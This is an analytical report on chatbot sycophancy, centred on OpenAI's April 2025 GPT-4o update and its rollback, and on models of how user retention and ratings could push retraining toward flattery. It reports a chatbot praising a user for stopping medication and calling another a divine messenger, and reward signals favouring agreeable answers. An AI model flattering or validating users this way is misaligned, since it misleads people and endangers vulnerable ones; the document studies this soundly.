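# Do flattering chatbots attract and keep vulnerable users, and does that make them more flattering?

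## How chatbots learn from their users, and what happened to GPT-4o in April 2025

In research on artificial intelligence, sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user beyond what the facts or the user's own interests warrant. In April 2025, for example, a user mockingly asked OpenAI's ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Warmth and politeness are not sycophancy by themselves. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, the assistant may empathise with a user's opinion but should not change its stance only to agree, and the facts in its answer should stay the same however the user words the question (quoted in Georgetown Law, *Tech Brief*, 2025).

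Validation-seeking users come to a chatbot mainly for reassurance, approval or confirmation of a belief, which makes them the obvious audience for a sycophantic one. Vulnerable users are those for whom a state such as psychosis, suicidal thoughts or severe loneliness makes uncritical agreement more dangerous. The groups overlap, but a student who wants praise for an essay is probably in no danger, and someone in a psychotic episode may only want help with a tax form. The worry is that flattery attracts and keeps these users, that their use and ratings then guide the next round of training, and that the next version flatters more. Whether this can happen depends on how a company uses its users' reactions to train a new model.

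### How a reaction becomes training

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, an OpenAI post of 2 May 2025, explains how the company trained and updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Engineers start with a base model, a neural network that has learned from a very large body of writing to continue text. In supervised fine-tuning, they adjust it to produce answers like a set of ideal ones, some written by people and some by existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model then answers prompts, a set of reward signals scores the answers, and an update makes higher-scoring answers more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. Between GPT-4o's launch in ChatGPT in May 2024 and the post, OpenAI released five major updates aimed at personality and helpfulness. These often combined many small changes that engineers had tested one at a time.

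The reward signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. OpenAI gave neither the weights nor the formula, but a simple weighted sum, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂, shows why the weights matter. In an invented example, a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the candid answer gets the higher reward, 0.76 to 0.63. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.64. Training would then push the model towards flattery, even though the signals are the same and no engineer asked for it.

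Users supply some of these scores themselves. The simplest kind is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down click on an answer. OpenAI values these clicks because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But a click records only how one answer struck one person at that moment, comes only from people who bother to click, and cannot show whether the advice later turned out well. A second kind comes from showing users two answers to the same query and asking which they prefer. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by To Vima, reports that researchers collected millions of these comparisons and trained updates on them, citing people involved in training GPT-4o.

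Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs offline evaluations, which test it on fixed sets of questions in mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Internal experts also spend time talking to it, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Safety evaluations can block a launch, but in April 2025 they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, mainly to track overall progress, but had no deployment test for sycophancy.

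The last step is the A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to a random group of users and compares their behaviour with that of the rest. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Because the group is chosen at random, if its members return more often, the new version is very probably the reason. The result is usually an average, though, which can hide a small group of users who respond very differently.

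Users can influence a chatbot in two ways. Their ratings can enter training as a reward signal, and their behaviour in an A/B test can determine which finished candidate the company releases. A company that builds many slightly different versions and keeps the one people come back to most is selecting for return visits, even if it trained none of them on user ratings.

### HH wins its test

The account of how this worked in April 2025 comes largely from current and former OpenAI staff. For their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 of them, some speaking with the company's approval and others anonymously.

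Retention, the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month, did not always matter at OpenAI. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, said that the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the product, and that colleagues accustomed to impressing the world with research demonstrations asked why that would matter. By April 2025, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, defended it by saying that people come back to a product they find useful.

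For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o from slightly different recipes, hoping to improve its science, coding and softer qualities such as intuition. They were also working on its memory of earlier conversations. The company picked the handful of versions with the best scores on intelligence and safety, then tested them on samples of users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

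HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of that team told the Times that HH "felt off" and that it was too eager to prolong the conversation and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. A researcher had already described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI released HH anyway because it had scored well on the company's metrics.

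### Release, complaints and rollback

OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI described "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at steering conversations towards productive outcomes.

Users complained immediately. When a user on X called the model "very yes-man like" that same Friday, Altman agreed and promised a fix, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025). Dozens of ChatGPT users posted answers on Reddit that they found too affirming. One said they had told ChatGPT they had decided to stop taking medication, and it replied that it was proud and honoured their "journey", Gerken reported for the BBC in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic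 pulled*. OpenAI declined to comment on that case. Another user made up a version of the trolley problem, a puzzle about whom to save from a runaway tram, in which the driver saves a toaster instead of several animals, and ChatGPT praised the choice. Georgetown Law collected more serious reports, including one from a user who said that after an hour of conversation the model insisted they were a divine messenger.

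These are users' own accounts and screenshots, and some users were deliberately trying to elicit flattery. One user on X asked ChatGPT whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and it answered that this might be closer to the truth than they realised. Such examples show what the model could produce, but not how often ordinary users encountered it.

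By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Altman wrote on X that recent updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night engineers changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, to limit the damage quickly. A full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours, reaching free users before paying ones. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

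The older version that OpenAI restored was also criticised as sycophantic. The Times identified it as a late-March model that staff called GG, which fits the 27 March update in OpenAI's release notes, though the notes do not use that name. OpenAI had advertised that update as more intuitive, creative and collaborative. But Altman complained about "the last couple of" updates, and the notes list no other GPT-4o update between late January and 25 April. The Times therefore counted GG among the versions he found too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The Journal also described the restored model as still sycophantic, while OpenAI called it "more balanced".

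So the rollback undid only one of a series of changes. Some of the odder reports also predate HH. In March, Altman and other leaders were already receiving emails from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. Anyone who compares the weeks before and after 28 April will misread the result if they assume a neutral chatbot replaced a flattering one.

### What OpenAI blamed

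OpenAI gave its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in the week of the rollback. It blamed the failure on paying too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The company wrote that the model had drifted towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

In its post of 2 May, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs feedback. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback, which sometimes favours agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift. The invented numbers above illustrate this mechanism. OpenAI did not say what the primary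 signal was. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI staff publicly emphasised other factors. Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour, wrote on Reddit that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback from users. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Both explanations can be true, because a system message can bring out or suppress a tendency that came from training. But McLaughlin's account suggests that part of the problem lay outside training.

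It is also unclear how new the thumbs signal was. Willison (2025), an independent software developer commenting on the post in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using thumbs data in this way for the first time after collecting it for a couple of years. But OpenAI's first post described teaching models with thumbs feedback as ordinary practice. In August 2024, the company had also announced a GPT-4o update, recommending it mainly because users "tend to prefer" it, and had mentioned research methods based on user feedback. Together with the millions of head-to-head comparisons, this suggests that users' tastes were shaping GPT-4o well before April 2025 and that the April signal gave them more weight.

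None of this evidence directly tests the cause. A clean test would train the same update with and without the thumbs signal and compare the results, but OpenAI has not described one. It said only that, in its "early assessment", the changes "may have played a part". Georgetown Law noted that by the end of July 2025 the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification.

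OpenAI promised to treat personality and similar problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good, and to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process. It also planned to run an opt-in trial phase for some releases and to give more weight to hands-on testing and to long-term satisfaction in the feedback it collects.

### Where the company's account and its employees' differ

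The two accounts agree on the main sequence of events. OpenAI wrote that A/B results were positive but that some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. It said it launched the model because users in the trial had responded well, and that this was "the wrong call".

The accounts diverge on three matters of some weight.

Of everything reported about this episode, return visits bear most directly on whether flattery keeps users. The claim that people were more likely to come back daily with HH comes from the four employees, and no published figure gives the size of the increase. OpenAI wrote only that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. It lists usage patterns among the things an A/B test measures, but it did not say what they showed for HH.

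OpenAI and the employees leave different impressions of how much the company knew when it chose to launch. OpenAI stated that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The employees described a Slack channel devoted to sycophancy. Both accounts may be true if the channel ran alongside the formal testing, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

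OpenAI attributed the flattery to several interacting changes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that examined HH found a single cause, too much weight on the exchanges that users had liked. Both explanations involve users' thumbs ratings, so it is fairly certain that the ratings contributed, but it is unclear whether they would have been enough without the other changes.

### Why the trial users liked what the public disliked

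Users in the trial preferred HH, but within a day or two of its release that same month, OpenAI's most vocal users hated it.

One explanation is that people tire of flattery with repeated exposure. Fortune published a remark that a more flattering answer probably wins a side-by-side comparison, but that people come to hate flattery when it is everywhere. A preference test scores one answer at a time, so it could miss irritation that builds up over fifty answers. OpenAI's comments about short-term feedback also support this explanation. It fits the preference result well but the data on daily return less well, because irritated users should have come back less often, unless the trial ended before the irritation set in.

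The two verdicts may also have come from different people. Those who post screenshots on X and Reddit are a small and unusual fraction of 500 million weekly users, and are probably more alert than most to changes in a model's manner. Most users could have mildly enjoyed HH, or not noticed it, while a minority loathed it and said so. More important here, the rise in daily return could have come mostly from a small group who liked the flattery very much, while the average user's habits barely changed. The overall average could be the same as if most users had liked it mildly.

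A breakdown of the A/B result by type of user would help a lot in deciding between these, but OpenAI has not published one. The trial also could not show whether flattery attracts new users, because everyone in it already used ChatGPT. HH was public for about four days, too short for the mix of users to change much.

### Four steps and four views

The claim that flattering chatbots attract and keep vulnerable or validation-seeking users, and become more flattering as a result, has four steps, each of which can be true or false regardless of the others.

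1. Attraction: a flattering chatbot draws in more of these users than a less flattering one would.
2. Retention: flattery makes them more likely to come back.
3. Feedback: their ratings and habits reach the developer, and favour flattery more than other people's do.
4. Retraining: the developer trains on those signals, or picks versions by them, and the next model flatters more.

The GPT-4o episode supports some of these claims better than others. The employees' account of HH supports retention for users on average, but doesn't identify which users. The thumbs signal shows that feedback from ChatGPT's users in general can be used in training and, according to OpenAI, push the model towards flattery. That could happen without any vulnerable users if ordinary people also give praise a thumbs-up. There is only a hint of evidence on attraction. OpenAI wrote in its May post that people had begun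 to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice to a degree it had not seen a year earlier, but it did not say why, and a better or more familiar product could have drawn them without any flattery. There were later reports of delusions that grew in long conversations with chatbots, but it is unclear whether the chatbots caused these beliefs or the users already held them.

There are four competing views of the claim. The first is that flattering chatbots attract and keep people who want validation while others drift away, and the remaining users' reactions make the model more flattering. The second is that almost everyone likes agreement, so a chatbot trained on ordinary people's approval becomes sycophantic without any special group of users. The third is that sycophancy comes from the people whom companies pay to score answers and from the training methods built on their scores, while users'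 demands play little part. The fourth is that distress, loneliness and a shortage of other help bring people to chatbots, and that they would come and stay even if the chatbots flattered them less.

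## First view: flattery selects the users who want it

On this view, a flattering chatbot changes the mix of people who use it and then learns from those who remain. This can happen without any engineer intending it or any individual user changing. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects users' own explanations of the flattery. Some users thought that ChatGPT learns from people who want validation and then treats everyone else the same way.

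### The dispute over Replika

OpenAI's staff argued about a related worry before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 the company let outside developers build on its language models, and one company that did so was Replika, which makes an app for creating AI friends. Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their companions and that sexual conversations were common. Use of the app grew rapidly during the pandemic, so OpenAI's safety and policy researchers looked at it more closely. Steven Adler, who worked on that research, recalled that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies.

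Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how its technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. In memos and Slack messages afterward, Krueger and some colleagues said that letting Replika use the models was risky, while others said adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for "adult content". Krueger later said that training chatbots to engage people and keep them coming back had carried risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

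The episode shows that people in a fragile state can gather around an app that offers constant affection, and that OpenAI knew it. It's weaker evidence about flattery itself, because everyone who downloaded Replika was presumably looking for some kind of company, and the pandemic made many people lonely. The Times's account also doesn't suggest that OpenAI trained its models on the reactions of Replika's users.

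### Changing users and changing who the users are

This view depends on a distinction that David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike drew in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) between changing who uses a system and changing what its users want. Suppose a company judges a news recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks. Through self-selection, an outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and alienate moderate ones. The recommender's accuracy will then rise because the remaining readers are easier to predict, even though its predictions for any given reader are no better. The recommender can also change what a given reader wants, for example because people who have seen a false story once find it more believable the next time.

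Chatbots could change users as well as select them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models one way this might happen. The user tells the chatbot a hypothesis, the chatbot supplies examples that fit it, and the user treats them as fresh evidence. Each example makes the user more confident but no closer to the truth, even though they reason perfectly and have no bias towards their own idea. The model follows one person and leaves out who joins or quits. If chatbots do convert people this way, the number of validation-seeking users grows faster, but the first view doesn't depend on conversion.

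### A simple model

Let p be the share of a chatbot's users who are validation-seeking. Let s be its sycophancy, on a scale from 0, the level that other users like best, to 1, the level that validation-seeking users like best. Each month a fraction rᵥ(s) of the validation-seeking users come back, and a fraction rₑ(s) of everyone else. If nobody new joins, next month's share is

p′ = p·rᵥ(s) / [p·rᵥ(s) + (1 − p)·rₑ(s)]

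The rule is simpler in terms of odds, the ratio of validation-seeking users to other users. The odds grow by a factor of rᵥ/rₑ each month.

People also differ in how much feedback they give. If a validation-seeking user gives a times as much as anyone else, the group's share of all feedback is

q = a·p / (a·p + 1 − p)

Finally, the developer moves s towards what the feedback rewards. If one group wants 1 and the other wants 0, the level that minimises the average squared distance from what people want, weighted by feedback, is q itself. A simple retraining rule is therefore

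s′ = s + η(q − s)

where η, between 0 and 1, is how far each update goes. A developer who ignores user feedback has an η of zero. Real developers also reward accuracy and safety, which this rule leaves out for now.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of users are validation-seeking, and that 98% of them come back each month, compared with 95% of other users. The ratio of validation-seeking users to others then grows by a factor of 0.98/0.95, or about 1.032, each month and about 1.45 over a year, which raises the validation-seeking share from 5% to 7.1%.

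Now suppose that each validation-seeking user gives five times as much feedback as any other user. These users then supply 21% of the feedback on the first day and 28% after a year. Unequal activity quadruples their share immediately, while a year of selective departures adds only about a third to that. Research on whether this group steers a chatbot should therefore measure who gives feedback before measuring who leaves.

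If nobody joined, the chatbot would lose about 45% of its users in the year, which is unrealistic. ChatGPT grew from about 500 million weekly users in April 2025 to 900 million (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*) by February 2026. If newcomers exactly replace the people who leave, and 5% of newcomers are validation-seeking, the share of validation-seeking users rises more slowly and eventually stops rising.

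| | At the start | After 12 months, no newcomers | After 12 months, newcomers replace leavers | In the long run, newcomers replace leavers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 5% | 7.1% | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Share of feedback | 21% | 28% | 26% | 40% |

In the long run, the odds that a user is validation-seeking equal the odds for a newcomer multiplied by (1 − rₑ)/(1 − rᵥ), which is 2.5 here. The validation-seeking share takes about 32 months to get halfway to its final level, and a company will have replaced its model several times by then.

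Short A/B tests are also biased towards the most active users. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a website with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who visit on half of all days. A one-day test includes about 150 of them, and two-thirds are heavy users. If validation-seeking users in the example above came daily and others came one day in five, they would make up 21% of a one-day test. Over two weeks, nearly everyone would visit at least once, and the figure would fall to about 5%. Real products often have many people who hardly ever visit, and Wang and colleagues proved that in that case doubling a test's length only halves the bias. Their correction assumes that the new version doesn't change how often people visit, which would be false for HH if it really did bring people back more often.

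Selection can also make a chatbot appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose validation-seeking users approve of 90% of answers and everyone else approves of 70%. As validation-seeking users' share of feedback rises from 21% to 28%, the average approval rate rises from about 74% to 76%, though no answer has improved. Return rates are less prone to this error, because users who leave over flattery lower the return rate of the version that flattered them. So this view is probably stronger where developers train on ratings than where they pick versions by retention.

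Picking versions can still do harm, though. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender whose choices affected both its readers' interests and who kept reading. They compared ordinary training with a method that trains many copies at once, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best, and randomly varies their settings. With the second method, readers' interests drifted earlier, faster and further, and the readership changed more for the same level of performance. A company that repeatedly builds several candidates and keeps the most popular does something similar by hand. The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so the result shows only that selection among versions can speed it up.

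### When the loop grows, settles or dies out

In the worked example the two retention rates never change, so the share rises whether or not the chatbot becomes more flattering. A self-reinforcing loop needs the ratio rᵥ/rₑ to rise with s. Suppose that validation-seeking users leave a candid chatbot faster than others do, and that the others leave a very flattering one faster. At some level of flattery in between, both groups leave at the same rate. Above that level, the validation-seeking share grows, user feedback favours flattery more strongly, the next version flatters more and the gap in retention widens. Below it, the share shrinks and each version flatters less, until few validation-seeking users are left.

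Because of the threshold, the feedback ratio can determine whether the loop grows. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the developer follows the feedback fully, so that s equals q. If 5% of users seek validation and give five times as much feedback as the others, s starts at 0.21 and the loop dies out. If they give ten times as much, s starts at 0.34 and the loop grows. Growth stops at 1, the most flattery these users want, unless the chatbot has meanwhile made them want more.

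The model is a simplified version of one in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* by Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018). They were concerned with speech recognisers that understand minority accents badly. Speakers with those accents give up, the company's data contains fewer of them, and the retrained recogniser understands them even less. In their notation the expected number of users in group k next round is

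λₖ′ = λₖ·ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

Here Rₖ is the group's average error, ν is the fraction who stay at that level of error, and bₖ is the number of newcomers. After each round the company retrains to minimise average error over the users it has. In one simulation, the model at first served two groups of 1,000 almost equally well. One group then lost a few users through random fluctuations, and the retrained model served the other slightly better. After 500 rounds, the group that lost users had almost vanished from the data.

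They also worked out a case by hand that is close to the chatbot one. Two groups of equal size want the answers −1 and +1, and people's dissatisfaction is the squared distance from what they want. The answer 0 treats both groups equally, but this balance is unstable if a measure of how much a small change in the mix hurts one group exceeds a measure of how steady the user numbers are. If the chance that a user stays is e to the power of minus their dissatisfaction, the two measures are 4 and about 3.4, so any disturbance shifts the service towards one group. Newcomers can't restore the balance here, because a perfectly served user never leaves and the favoured group grows without limit. If even satisfied users sometimes quit, as they surely do, the mix would settle, though perhaps very unevenly. Retention can also depend on something other than accuracy. In *Group Retention when Using Machine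 Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019), loan applicants may stay because the system approves them, which is closer to the chatbot case.

I think the awkward part for the first view is which group wins.

In Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, a small group tends to lose because it counts for less in the average, gets worse service and leaves. A 5% minority of validation-seeking users should lose in the same way. If they gave feedback at five times the usual rate, they would have to grow to a sixth of all users to supply half of all feedback. At the retention rates of the worked example, that takes about 43 months with no newcomers. With newcomers it never happens, because the minority's share stops at 11.6%. For the minority's taste to prevail, its members must give feedback at far more than five times the usual rate, or most other users must mind the flattery so little that the developer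 has little reason to remove it.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a wider theory of loops like Hashimoto and colleagues', in which predictions change what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a model performatively stable if it is already the best model for the data its own use produces, so retraining would leave it unchanged. Repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the error function is smooth and strongly convex, roughly a bowl with one clear bottom, and if a small change in the model causes only a small enough change in the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

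For chatbots, this suggests the loop should settle if users react only mildly to a change in tone. But Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same data, whereas a chatbot's user base also depends on its earlier versions. Someone who quit over HH's flattery may not have come back after the rollback.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, dealt with stronger reactions. He split what the developer measures into a stable part, f\*, which doesn't depend on the model (the quality of a video, say), and a part that the current model f causes by being in use. Retraining then follows

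f′ = (α·f\* + β·f) / (1 + δ)

where α is the strength of the stable part, β is the strength of the model's own influence, and δ is a penalty on large predictions that the developer chooses. The process settles if β, taken without its sign, is smaller than 1 + δ. With β at 0.5 and no penalty, it settles at twice the stable part. With β at 1.2 and no penalty it grows every round, but a penalty of 0.5 makes it settle at 3.3 times the stable part. In other words, a developer can stop even a strong loop from running away.

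In a chatbot, the stable part might be whether an answer is correct, and β might be the influence of approval from users the previous version kept. OpenAI's explanation of April 2025, that the update had weakened a reward signal that limited sycophancy, fits this picture fairly well. But if people like agreement whichever chatbot they use, that preference belongs to the stable part, and retraining will settle on some flattery even if the chatbot doesn't select for users who want it.

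Even if the loop settles, the result may not be good. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) contains examples in which the stable point is arbitrarily worse than the best model available.

Small accidents early on can also decide the outcome. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a small language model did shopping tasks for simulated users. An automatic judge interpreted the users' reactions, and the model learned from its judgments each night. Two of five runs scored 55 and 57 by day 14, close to the 62 of runs that learned from the true outcomes. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 on the first day and never recovered. In each of those three, the judge had counted one to three polite goodbyes from disappointed shoppers as successes. The experiment did not test flattery or users leaving for good, but it shows that a system that learns from users' reactions can easily go wrong if it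 counts politeness as success.

### When users can choose another chatbot

The models described so far have only one chatbot, and users who leave it drop out of the model. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) model groups of users who divide their time among several services and shift towards those that serve them better, while each service retrains on the users it has. Apart from some fragile exceptions, the only stable outcomes are those in which each group uses a single service. In one simulation, three groups started evenly split between two services, and a slight disturbance ended the even split. They give the example of two language models, one good at creative writing and the other at homework, each of which may attract more of the questions it already handles well.

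For flattery, this means that validation-seeking users could gather around one or two very agreeable chatbots while the rest of the market becomes more candid. The average level of sycophancy might then hardly change, even though the loop was working as the first view describes. Replika would be a likely place for such a cluster, as would a general chatbot with an unusually warm personality.

Dean and colleagues also found that total dissatisfaction never rises as people sort themselves among services, and that having more services tends to lower it. But they measure a service's quality by how well it fits its users. If fit is measured by approval, a chatbot that agrees with all of a person's delusions would count as serving that person very well.

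### What the view predicts, and what it assumes

If flattery attracts these users, a more flattering release should bring in more validation-seeking newcomers than the previous version. If 10% of newcomers in the worked example were validation-seeking instead of 5%, their share of all users would settle at about 22% instead of 11.6%. But the prediction assumes that people know how a chatbot behaves before they try it, and choose it for that reason. Replika's users plausibly did, while many people may come to ChatGPT for help with work or school and learn how it behaves afterwards.

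If this view is right, the gap in retention between the two groups should widen as flattery increases. The employees' account of HH gives only an average, and so does *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), in which people rated themselves 13% more likely to use a chatbot again after sycophantic answers. There is better evidence that tastes differ. In one of the studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6% of them, and they were especially likely to say it understood them best. Those who picked the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice. This is the kind of sorting the view needs, but each person made only one choice after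 short chats, and the preference for the sycophantic chatbot was too common to be a minority taste.

Conlon and Schwardmann's results count against the view, though the effects are small. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, on matters such as investments and sharing money, and discussed some of them with a chatbot. Making the chatbot more sycophantic than usual lowered its ratings by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 points for enjoyment on a five-point scale, and made people 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. The researchers suggest that existing chatbots may already flatter about as much as people like. But the averages could hide a small group who wanted more flattery, and few people look for reassurance when deciding how to invest.

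The view also predicts that validation-seeking users each give more feedback and reward flattery more than others do. The fivefold difference in the worked example is a guess. The closest evidence comes from *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of people who talk to invented characters on Character.AI. The 237 who agreed to share their chat logs were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves than those who refused. So people who volunteer data can differ a lot from those who don't, though sharing logs with researchers is different from rating a chatbot's replies. The difference in feedback might not need to change the chatbot for everyone, since in simulations a model trained on user approval can learn to treat susceptible users differently.

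Finally, if developers retrain on this feedback, successive models should become more sycophantic unless something else prevents it. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard opening messages to 54 models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. The first few models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but since 2024 the upward trend has been small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. At that pace, models would need about ten years to become as sycophantic as the version the researchers had deliberately made more sycophantic. This is hard to reconcile with a strong feedback loop across the whole industry, but easier to reconcile with a loop in a few products or one that developers have been working to counteract. The messages were also about economic decisions, where such a loop would be least visible.

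A developer could test the view's central claim directly by training the same model twice on a year of user feedback, once with the feedback as it came in and once with it weighted so that every user counted equally and the mix of users matched that of a year earlier. If the second version flattered much less, the selection of users would explain the flattery. If both flattered equally, the approval of ordinary users would be enough to explain it.

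## Second view: agreement appeals to almost everyone

On the second view, a chatbot can become sycophantic by learning from ordinary users' approval, with no change in who uses it. In the simple model of the feedback loop, zero on the sycophancy scale is the level ordinary users like best. The model doesn't specify how much flattery that level contains, but on this view it is a good deal. Even if the loop died out and hardly any validation-seeking users were left, the chatbot would still agree with people more than it should.

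This is fairly ordinary psychology, since people like to think of themselves as decent and sensible and enjoy hearing it from others. The social psychologist Anat Perry said of chatbots' small compliments that "it makes us feel good" in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

The best-known evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Myra Cheng and colleagues published in Science in March 2026. They studied social sycophancy, their term for approval of the user's actions, perspective or self-image. Fact-checking can miss this kind of flattery. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you", it flatters the user while contradicting them.

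The researchers tested 11 models. Four came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven were open-weight models, which anyone can download, from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. The 11,587 prompts included 3,027 requests for advice and 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as lying about when a document was sent. The other 2,000 were posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. In all 2,000, readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Another language model judged whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

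On the advice requests, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more often. The models also sided with 51% of the posters the forum had condemned and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

The headline finding that models affirm users' actions 49% more often than humans do almost certainly refers to percentage points. The figure is roughly the average of 48, 51 and 47, and the paper's charts label each bar with its difference from the human rate. That rate was zero for the forum posts, so a relative increase would be undefined there. On the advice requests, a difference of 48 points puts the models at about 87%, whereas a relative increase of 48% would put them at only 58%. Scientific American's wording, that a chatbot is "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm the user's view, suggests a relative increase.

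The rate also leaves out replies that neither endorsed nor rejected the user's action. A typical model took a clear position on only about 885 of the 3,027 advice requests. Chatbots seem to hedge often, but when they take a position, they usually side with the user.

The 39% figure may not be a fair human standard. In a letter to Science, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng (2026) accepted that training on user preference predictably produces sycophancy but questioned the comparison. Highly rated online comments may be a poor guide to how people behave face to face, and "humans are also likely to behave sycophantically" (letter quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). A friend who hears about your quarrel probably takes your side more often than a stranger on Reddit does.

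Cheng and colleagues replied, in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, that the right standard depends on the role a chatbot plays, and that users often want one chatbot to be adviser, editor and neutral outsider. They had compared chatbots with people who had no stake in the quarrel because many users see chatbots as neutral, and a second comparison with paid online workers gave similar results. They left open whether friends' responses would be closer to the chatbots'. This hardly matters for the second view, because if friends flatter as much as chatbots do, that is a further sign that people like flattery.

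### What one conversation does

The same paper reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. The researchers registered their analyses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dilemma adapted from the Reddit forum. They read a reply that either backed them or agreed with the forum, whose verdict they didn't know. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a live chatbot for eight rounds. The flattering version of the chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial chatbots do.

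The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering version, in points on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined dilemma, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dilemma, stated author varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
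| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who received flattery felt 25% to 62% more in the right, in relative terms, and were 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or make amends. When they wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had not been flattered. Flattery also raised trust in the chatbot's competence and integrity by 6% to 9%.

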